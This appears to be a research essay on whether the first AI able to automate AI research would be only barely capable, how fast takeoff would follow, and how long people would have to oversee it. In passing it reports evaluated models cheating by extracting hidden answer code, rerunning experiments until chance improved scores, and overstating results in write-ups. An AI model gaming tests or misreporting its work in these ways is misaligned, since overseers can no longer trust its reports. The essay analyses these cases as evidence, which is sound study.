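But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only in early September, so the four months of progress took just over two months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also suggests that progress has sped up, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a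 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When every developer's models are included, the figure is 1.4.

Faster progress makes the steps between models bigger unless companies also release models more often. If the horizon doubled every six weeks and models still arrived every three months, each model's horizon would be four times the previous one's, and the typical overshoot would rise from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.

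The newest steps between models are hard to measure by task length. METR considers its horizon estimates unreliable above 16 hours because few of its tasks are that long. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, far more than any plausible step between two models.

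A more direct approach is to compare how much models help with the same piece of research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a modest gain for two models more than one release apart. But people directed the work throughout, and an improvement that makes a person somewhat faster might make a much bigger difference to an AI working alone.

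### Smaller steps within one model

After a long first stage of training, mainly on text, a model goes through post-training, where it practises tasks and learns from how well it does. Developers can save a copy at any point during post-training and put it to work. If the horizon doubles every three months and a company saves a new version every week, each version improves on the last by about 5%, so the first version able to automate AI research would be very close to the threshold.

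Companies already use such versions before anyone outside sees them. METR recorded its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. To find the first system able to automate AI research, a company could test its saved copies in order, although a full evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks.

Developers can also give a finished model more computing power while it works, so that it can think for longer, make several attempts, or split the job among many copies. This makes the increase in ability from one model to the next more gradual. A model slightly below the threshold with the usual amount of computing power might pass it with ten times as much, so the first AI research done without people might come from a model that needs nearly all the computing power its owner can spare. Its margin would be small,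 and its successors would mostly do the same work with less computing power.

That assumes the model can turn extra computation into extra progress. It often can on tasks with a clear score, but in one recent test of open-ended research, agents stopped with more than half their budget unspent, even though their papers did not meet the agents' own standard.

Post-training and the compute used to run models may also explain why progress sped up after 2024. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that companies were expanding both from a low base and could not keep up that rate for long. The post forecast that doubling times would return towards seven months in 2026 or 2027, which would make the steps smaller. So far, the index figures from autumn 2026 show the opposite.

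### What agents can and can't do in AI research

Task length and benchmark indexes mostly measure work with a clear answer. To see how uneven AI's skills are, it helps to start with research tasks that a computer can score and move towards those that only an expert can judge.

PostTrainBench, one of the tasks a computer can score, gives an agent ten hours to improve a small open model's performance on a chosen benchmark. The model has finished only the first stage of training, and the agent must choose the data and the training method. Scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 within about six months, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). *AI R&D Automation* reports that human-tuned versions of the same small models score 51%. By August 2026 Locus, a research system from the startup Intology, had reached 44.7%, and Import AI (2026) reports that Locus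 beat the human baseline when given far more computing power.

Debugging is harder to turn into a test, because it needs real broken experiments. OpenAI collected 41 problems from its own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That was well above GPT-5.6 Sol's score but below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" ability at self-improvement. A laboratory without people would have to work around the nine unsolved problems or abandon the experiments.

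The system card also reports that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show the model can plan and run training at the largest scale, where a wrong choice can waste months.

Some systems attempt a whole research project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune 2026), published in *Nature*, presents The AI Scientist, which comes up with an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and one passed the first round of review. The bar was low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

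Peer review is also a noisy test. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed too much for its predictions to be trusted. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

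The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. But the researchers gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with ideas much like those of the human researchers. They then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments and never seriously changed course again. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on a method after five. In about fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it named many of the flaws the authors later found. The agents needed to redesign the study, but they added caveats to their claims instead.

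Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults, so the problem was not limited to one model.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique. The result could be measured, but the agents weren't told how to achieve it. Their work was compared with a technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that technique. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

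GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither made this clear in its write-up.

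Later models did better but still fell short, although the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

The most recent evidence on judgement comes from METR's November update, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

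Automated research may need good tests more than anything else. Anthropic's work on automated alignment research suggests that agents can already make progress on almost any problem that has a sound measure of success, and that designing the measure is now the hard part.

### Why AI can settle famous conjectures and still botch a study

These failures look strange next to AI's record in mathematics. In 2026 AI disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems.

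Settling a famous conjecture requires choosing a promising approach and giving up on bad ones, so AI can make good choices over a long piece of work, at least in mathematics. Mathematics may be different because proofs can be checked. If a system has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 99% chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts, and the failures can be found by checking and discarded.

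Suppose an imperfect AI reviewer has to choose among 5,000 research projects with the same 0.1% success rate. About five will be good. If the reviewer approves all five good projects and 1% of the bad ones, it will approve about 55 projects, of which about 50 are bad, and a laboratory that built on all of them would be relying mostly on bad research.

Research judgement therefore looks like the lagging skill, particularly the ability to tell good work from bad when no test can settle it. People still make these judgements inside the companies, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

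Present models have weaknesses besides judgement. The nine unsolved bugs were engineering problems, and so was at least part of the failure to rebuild a known training method. In March 2026 METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the projects' tests. In November Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

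AI research may also need less judgement than these tests demand. Much of AI development is raising well-defined scores, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it depends on open-ended work. In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported that the instructions given to Sol were fairly vague.

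The minimal threshold is lower still, since it requires only some progress. A gain 15 per cent as large as that from a good human method would be enough if it were genuine and the AIs could repeat it. But it took people to discover how GPT-5.6 Sol had inflated its results, and in a laboratory without people, other AIs would have to catch such inflation. For now, METR (2026) thinks Claude Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, although it found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

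### A small margin in judgement and a large one elsewhere

If judgement is the last skill to reach the required level, the step-size figures suggest that the first AI that can automate AI research will have judgement only slightly better than the work requires. With a new model every three months, its judgement would typically be about six weeks of progress beyond the minimum, and less if the company tests versions saved during post-training.

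This assumes that judgement improves as steadily as task length has, and there is little data on that. The best available comes from Anthropic's test of models at moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. The models' success rate rose by 13 percentage points in five months, which is fast but not a sudden jump.

The margin in other skills depends on how long judgement takes to catch up. Agents could already do the engineering for a conference paper in the summer of 2026. The table shows how much their engineering horizon would grow before judgement catches up.

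| Delay before judgement is good enough | Growth in engineering horizon, doubling every 3 months | Growth in engineering horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 256 times | 11 times |

Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy within a couple of years, which fits the bottom row. An AI that could only just choose its own research questions would then handle engineering tasks between 11 and 256 times as long as those AI could handle in 2026. It would not be 256 times as good an engineer, because task length has no fixed relation to ability. Running a frontier laboratory also takes harder engineering than writing a paper, so the AI would need part of that growth to reach the minimum. The surplus would probably still be large, and it would be larger in skills like mathematics, where AI is already further ahead.

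Newer results could change either half of this estimate. Kirgis and colleagues plan repeat trials that will include Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If grades rose from 1 or 2 out of 6 to 5 within one generation of models, judgement would be improving in large steps, and the first AI able to automate AI research could be well above the minimum even in its weakest skill. A slow rise through 3 and 4 would be evidence that the margin will be small.

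The surplus in other skills would shrink if developers found a way to train judgement directly. Kirgis and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for papers that AI reviewers rate highly, since those reviewers already spot many of the faults that experts do. But both papers in the trials were bad, so nobody yet knows whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

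## How fast progress would go from a barely sufficient start

An AI that can barely do AI research might build a far better successor within months, or it might improve so slowly that its owner hardly benefits. Which happens depends on how much research the AI gets done at first, and on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

### A model that assumes a margin of zero

Tom Davidson, a researcher now at Forethought, published an influential model of takeoff in 2023. The model assumes that training an AI to do every cognitive task in the economy takes a certain amount of effective compute, and that training one to do only some of those tasks takes less. In Davidson's central case, an AI able to do 20% of the tasks needs about one ten-thousandth as much effective compute as an AI able to do them all.

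The model then simulates spending on chips and research year by year. Whenever the largest training run meets one of the requirements, AI takes over another share of the tasks. Some of those tasks are in chip design and AI research, so effective compute grows faster and AI reaches the next requirement sooner. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from 20% of tasks to 100%.

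In a model like this, the first AI able to do every task is always barely able to, because effective compute rises smoothly and must reach the last requirement before passing it. The model assumes this smooth rise, so it isn't evidence for the conjecture. Its last requirement is also demanding, since an AI that meets it can replace people at every task, whereas an AI at the minimal threshold might do the same tasks so badly that research slowed to a hundredth of its speed. Estimating the effect of such a weak start requires a model of how research output depends on the researchers.

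### How progress can speed itself up

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, and *E* is research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, *E*^λ / *A*^β, which rises with research labour and falls as software improves.

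While people do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AIs do all of it, better software also means more labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, for example, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues assume, more doubtfully, that a gain in ability also raises labour in proportion. In both cases *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*, and the growth rate becomes

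*k*^λ *A*^(λ−β).

This rate rises as the software improves if the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort (*r*), is above 1. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress fades.

For a worked example, Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They put the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of training. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about eight and a half doublings, or 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take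 about five weeks.

This calculation starts from today's pace of research and doesn't add any speedup from having many AIs. It therefore already assumes a fairly modest first system, one that keeps research going about as fast as before.

### How uncertain the returns are

The forecast is very sensitive to *r*. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and changes only λ.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
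|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | never |
| 1.0 | the same | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 0.53 times | 9 months |

Chan and colleagues average estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values are between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three areas. The first two include values low enough that progress would fade.

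Researchers estimate *r* from past growth in software quality and research labour. If quality has grown at a steady rate, the extra labour must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and *r* equals the growth rate of quality divided by that of labour. For instance, if quality doubled every five months while labour doubled every seven, *r* would be 1.4. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that quality growing faster than research inputs suggests the feedback loop would explode.

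Both growth rates are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in an area, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Chips also became far more plentiful over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra compute, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, and including them would make *r* higher.

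A λ of 1.40 is surprising, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

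Ord also uses *r*, but for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Both definitions put the dividing line at 1. With the figures above, both give 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, *r* would be 2 by the definition used here and 1.5 by Ord's.

### Twenty million researchers, at a discount

Progress could start much faster than today's pace if a company's AI workforce were large enough. Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers assumes expert-level AIs. A barely sufficient AI would waste many of its tokens on dead ends, repeated work and checks that miss mistakes. If each token were 100 times less useful, the workforce would be equivalent to 200,000 researchers, with a range of 20,000 to 2 million because the original figure is uncertain. If the company also kept nine-tenths of its capacity for customers, the central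 figure would drop to 20,000 and the lowest to 2,000.

Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers today. Copies of even a very poor AI researcher could therefore do the work of several times that many people, although on the least favourable figures they would only roughly match the present workforce. If no capacity were set aside for customers, 20 million AI researchers would be equivalent to just 5,000 experts only if each AI token were 4,000 times less useful than an expert's.

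The discount would also quickly matter less. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a company could run 100 times as many copies for the same money after eight months to just over two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

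All these figures are based on measuring research in days of work, with a hundred bad days worth one good one. This might be reasonable for debugging, where many attempts can run side by side and a test shows which one worked. It is much less reasonable for choosing a new approach, because a hundred people who would each overlook an idea may still overlook it when they work together.

### Chips for experiments

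Extra AI researchers would also have to share the chips they need for experiments. Suppose a good researcher's experiments lead to an improvement one time in five, and a barely sufficient AI's one time in a hundred. The AI has to run twenty times as many experiments to find the same number of improvements. More copies of the AI can do the extra work, but the chips are already in use. If the number of experiments limits progress, research goes at a twentieth of the speed it would with good researchers, however many copies the company runs.

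Poor judgement therefore slows progress more than slow coding does, and judgement seems to be the skill in which the first AI able to automate AI research will be closest to the minimum needed. AI may have better judgement than the example supposes, since Chan and colleagues report that in some situations it is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

A formula from Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of chips would matter. In it, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the chips available for research. If 200,000 AI researchers replaced a staff of 5,000, labour would rise 40-fold and progress would be about 7.6 times as fast. With the full 20 million, it would be about 96 times as fast. Dividing each AI's usefulness by 100 therefore slows progress by a factor of about 13. Nobody has tested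 such formulas on increases this large, and Chan and colleagues point out that economists have mostly checked their models against growth of a few per cent a year.

The formula also assumes that labour can always partly make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the limited data available. According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends on how large experiments have to be. If the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible.

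More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit. Suppose a discovery halves the compute needed to train any given model. A company will use the freed compute to train a better model on the same chips, and testing ideas at close to that model's scale will take as large a share of the chips as before. The company can therefore run only as many such tests each year as it did before the discovery.

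However, small experiments might be good enough. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AIs might find better ways to do this. But the value of some discoveries becomes clear only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of training compute than with a little.

### Work that has to happen in order

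The need to run some experiments in sequence would also limit progress, even if chips were free. Suppose a line of research needs ten experiments, each taking a week and depending on the result of the one before. A million researchers would need ten weeks to finish it, the same as one researcher. The others could pursue different lines of research, but researchers would start with the best ones, so each additional line is likely to be worth less.

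The economist Philip Trammell built this limit into a growth model in July 2026. In the standard equation, adding labour can speed up progress without limit. In Trammell's model, research has bounded parallelizability, meaning there is a limit to how much a larger workforce can speed it up at any one time. An explosion then depends on an additional condition that can't be inferred from historical growth rates, because no field has ever had enough researchers to come near the limit.

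Faster researchers get around some of this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) contrasts a company whose staff are ten times as fast with a company that has ten times the staff. The fast researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside, so they get through a sequence of ideas ten times as quickly, which hiring more people doesn't achieve.

AIs think and type quickly, which speeds up those parts of each research step. A barely sufficient AI could lose much of this advantage if it often misreads results. For example, if each experiment takes a week, misreading one result and running three more experiments in the wrong direction would turn a one-week step into a four-week one.

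### How long one round takes

AI research also goes in rounds, in which one generation of AIs builds the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It can be seconds when an AI rewrites the software tools around itself, months when it improves the first stage of training, and decades when it designs new machines for making chips. Ord expects the gains from rewriting the tools to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

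In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, software quality rises continuously rather than in rounds, and each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. If λ is greater than β, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, about 19 months in their worked example. On a graph, the line for software quality becomes vertical at that point (a vertical asymptote). Chan and colleagues don't expect this to happen, and treat it as a sign that the equation eventually stops being accurate.

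Ord shows that growth in rounds has to meet a much stricter condition. Each round adds only a finite amount, so software quality can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.

In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs take over making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the *n*th round of improvement takes 1/*n* years instead, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit. There is then no vertical asymptote, meaning no date at which speed becomes infinite,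 however much each round achieves.

Real rounds probably can't shrink that far, since large training runs can take three months or more. If the AIs improve only once every three months, with *r* = 1.39 and the same starting pace as in the table of doublings, progress becomes ten times as fast after seven rounds, or 21 months instead of 17. Three-month rounds therefore make little difference at first. They matter afterwards, because the eighth round alone would have to improve software quality nearly 300-fold for growth to keep following the equation.

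Ord thinks it more plausible that each round will bring a similar percentage gain. Progress would then start at the pace of human research, speed up as AIs shortened the rounds, settle at a much faster, steady rate of growth once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as it approached some limit. Ord stresses that the steady phase could still be dangerous. If AIs made research ten times as fast and it never accelerated again, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

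### Progress while people still do part of the work

The feedback loop can start before AI has replaced every human researcher. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. By Amdahl's law, even a small share of remaining tasks can greatly limit the speedup. But if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, that share shrinks before it can stop the acceleration.

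Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied this possibility in a 2026 paper covering both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that automating research in both areas fast enough could in principle trigger an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. Better chips let a company run more AI researchers and more experiments, which eases the shortage that software progress alone cannot fix. But improving hardware also involves factories and construction, so each round of progress takes much longer. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues based on the paper, extends the argument to the rest of the economy, where abundant AI could speed up other technologies and the production of goods.

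*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, July 2026), by Tom Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists, examines a lower bar called self-sustaining acceleration. This means that AIs alone can keep making AI progress faster, with no growth in human staff, training compute or any other outside input. A software-driven intelligence explosion would require this. The paper's aim is to determine whether to expect AI abilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years. Chan and colleagues read the paper as finding that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the required level, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

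Reaching the minimal threshold for automating AI research is different from achieving self-sustaining acceleration. A barely adequate AI could make some progress alone without that progress ever speeding up. AI could also make progress accelerate without any increase in staff, yet miss the threshold because it still depends on those staff for a few essential decisions.

### What has happened at Anthropic

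The best measurement of this feedback so far comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

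METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate for all developers' models was lower, at 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies fit their models more closely to the benchmarks.

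Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97.

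METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed to the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made them to avoid helping other developers speed up.

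Cotra argues that for AI progress to double in speed, researchers' labour must be boosted by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If software accounts for 60% of it and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve about 2.7 times as fast for the total to double. Software progress requires experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to software. Making software improve two to three times as fast would therefore take a labour boost of about four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find sooner when progress is faster, Cotra's final guess is around ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

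In a reply titled *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. These chips are separate from those used for the main training runs, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such an increase. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if only labour increases, but twice as much is enough if the chips for experiments also double. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

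The dispute matters for takeoff because AIs can multiply their own labour much more easily than a company can multiply its chips. If extra chips caused half of the speed-up, more AI labour would accelerate progress less than Cotra's figures suggest.

Even on METR's reading, one doubling of the pace doesn't show that it will double again. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. But Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will explode, since the returns may change later. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs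 of life".

The doubling does change what a barely sufficient AI has to compete with. A company's staff already work with AI assistance, which Cotra estimates makes their research about ten times as fast. If they left and were replaced by an AI that could only match the unassisted staff of 2023, the company's research would slow down badly.

### When a small margin slows takeoff

The effect of a weak start depends first on whether people keep working. The table shows what would happen if they left and AIs carried on at various fractions of today's pace. The calculation uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 and ignores limits on chips, parallel work and generation time.

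| AIs' pace alone, compared with today's | First doubling of software quality | Time until progress is ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 years | 158 years |
| 10% | 3.8 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 6 months | 23 months |
| 100% | 4.5 months | 17 months |
| 300% | 1.5 months | 4 months |

An AI in the top row has passed the minimal threshold but would take more than a century to reach the speeds that worry people. An AI in the third row would barely meet Cotra's test for full automation and would take less than two years.

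In practice, people would stay, so the wait in the top row would be far shorter. With λ at 1.40, AIs that manage 1% of today's pace are doing the work of about 4% of today's research workforce. To match the whole workforce, they have to become 27 times as productive. That takes a little under five doublings, or about 21 months if people keep software quality doubling every 4.5 months. Whether the first AI is barely good enough therefore hardly affects when takeoff begins, because the company's ordinary progress soon improves AI beyond that level.

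Once AIs have taken over AI research, a slow start matters much more if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 1.39, AIs that start at today's pace take 17 months to reach the starting pace of AIs that begin ten times as fast, so the slower start delays progress by 17 months. If *r* is 0.7, both groups slow down as they go, and the slower group never reaches the faster group's starting pace. In the first 17 months, the faster group achieves about eleven doublings, a 2,000-fold improvement in software, while the slower group achieves about three, an 8-fold improvement.

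Weak judgement combined with a shortage of chips would also slow takeoff, but perhaps not for long. In the earlier example, an AI whose experiments succeeded one time in a hundred progressed a twentieth as fast as a good researcher. If later versions learned to choose experiments as well as that researcher, progress would become twenty times as fast on the same chips. Chan and colleagues also note that if many mediocre researchers can't replace an excellent one, gains in ability will add more to research labour than their equation assumes. Progress from a barely sufficient first AI could therefore be slow for a long time and then accelerate more steeply.

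## How long people would have to oversee it

A barely sufficient AI might be easy to oversee if people had time to study it before it became much better than they are. How much time they would have depends on how long AIs stay barely sufficient, whether anyone notices when an AI reaches that level, and whether people can check all the work it produces.

### How long AIs would stay near the threshold

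In the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra guessed that AI would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. People would then have about three years to oversee it between adequacy and supremacy. The last stage is the shortest because, at parity, companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

The modelled case in which progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months starts when AIs alone can match today's pace of research. A barely adequate AI would be far slower, so the table adds the time AIs would need to reach that pace, assuming that people keep the research going in the meantime and software quality keeps doubling every 4.5 months.

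| Pace of the first able AI working alone, compared with today's | Time until AIs alone match today's pace | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 months | 38 months |
| 10% | 11 months | 28 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 20 months |
| 100% | none | 17 months |

On these figures, a small margin gives people up to 21 extra months. The total in the top row is close to Cotra's three years partly by luck, since the 1% is arbitrary and a tenfold pace is not the same as supremacy. If software improved twice as fast as the table assumes, all the times would halve.

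The early months are also more useful for oversight than the late ones, because software quality improves less than fivefold in the first half of the 17 months and about 80-fold in the second. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. In the first eleven weeks of the 17 months, software would improve by about 44%, so the findings of such an assessment would still roughly describe the AIs in use. In the last eleven weeks, it would improve almost ninefold, so the findings would be badly out of date by the time they were ready.

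People would therefore need to do most of their work early. They could study how the AIs go wrong and test corrections on systems they still understand. Governments would need the time too, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, as Chan and colleagues point out. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Three years might be long enough to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it, but one year probably wouldn't be.

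Some forecasters now expect less time than Cotra did. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only its AIs than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is close to Cotra's parity, which on the earlier dates would come around 2030. If AI has not yet reached adequacy and reaches parity in 2027, the gap between the two will be about a year at most. But the forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and researchers still dispute how much of that company's acceleration came from AI.

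### Whether anyone would notice the crossing

AI could become good enough to automate AI research without anyone noticing, and companies watch for other milestones instead. Anthropic has one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, whose current version took effect on July 8, 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet this milestone in two ways.

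One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have without much help from AI. The new pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

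Neither of these is the minimal threshold. An AI that could replace the whole staff at a competitive cost would be far above it. AIs that double a company's pace might still get stuck without people, so that doubling is most useful as an early warning.

In its November 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the company's July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. Even people with the company's internal data couldn't be sure whether the models had crossed it, though according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

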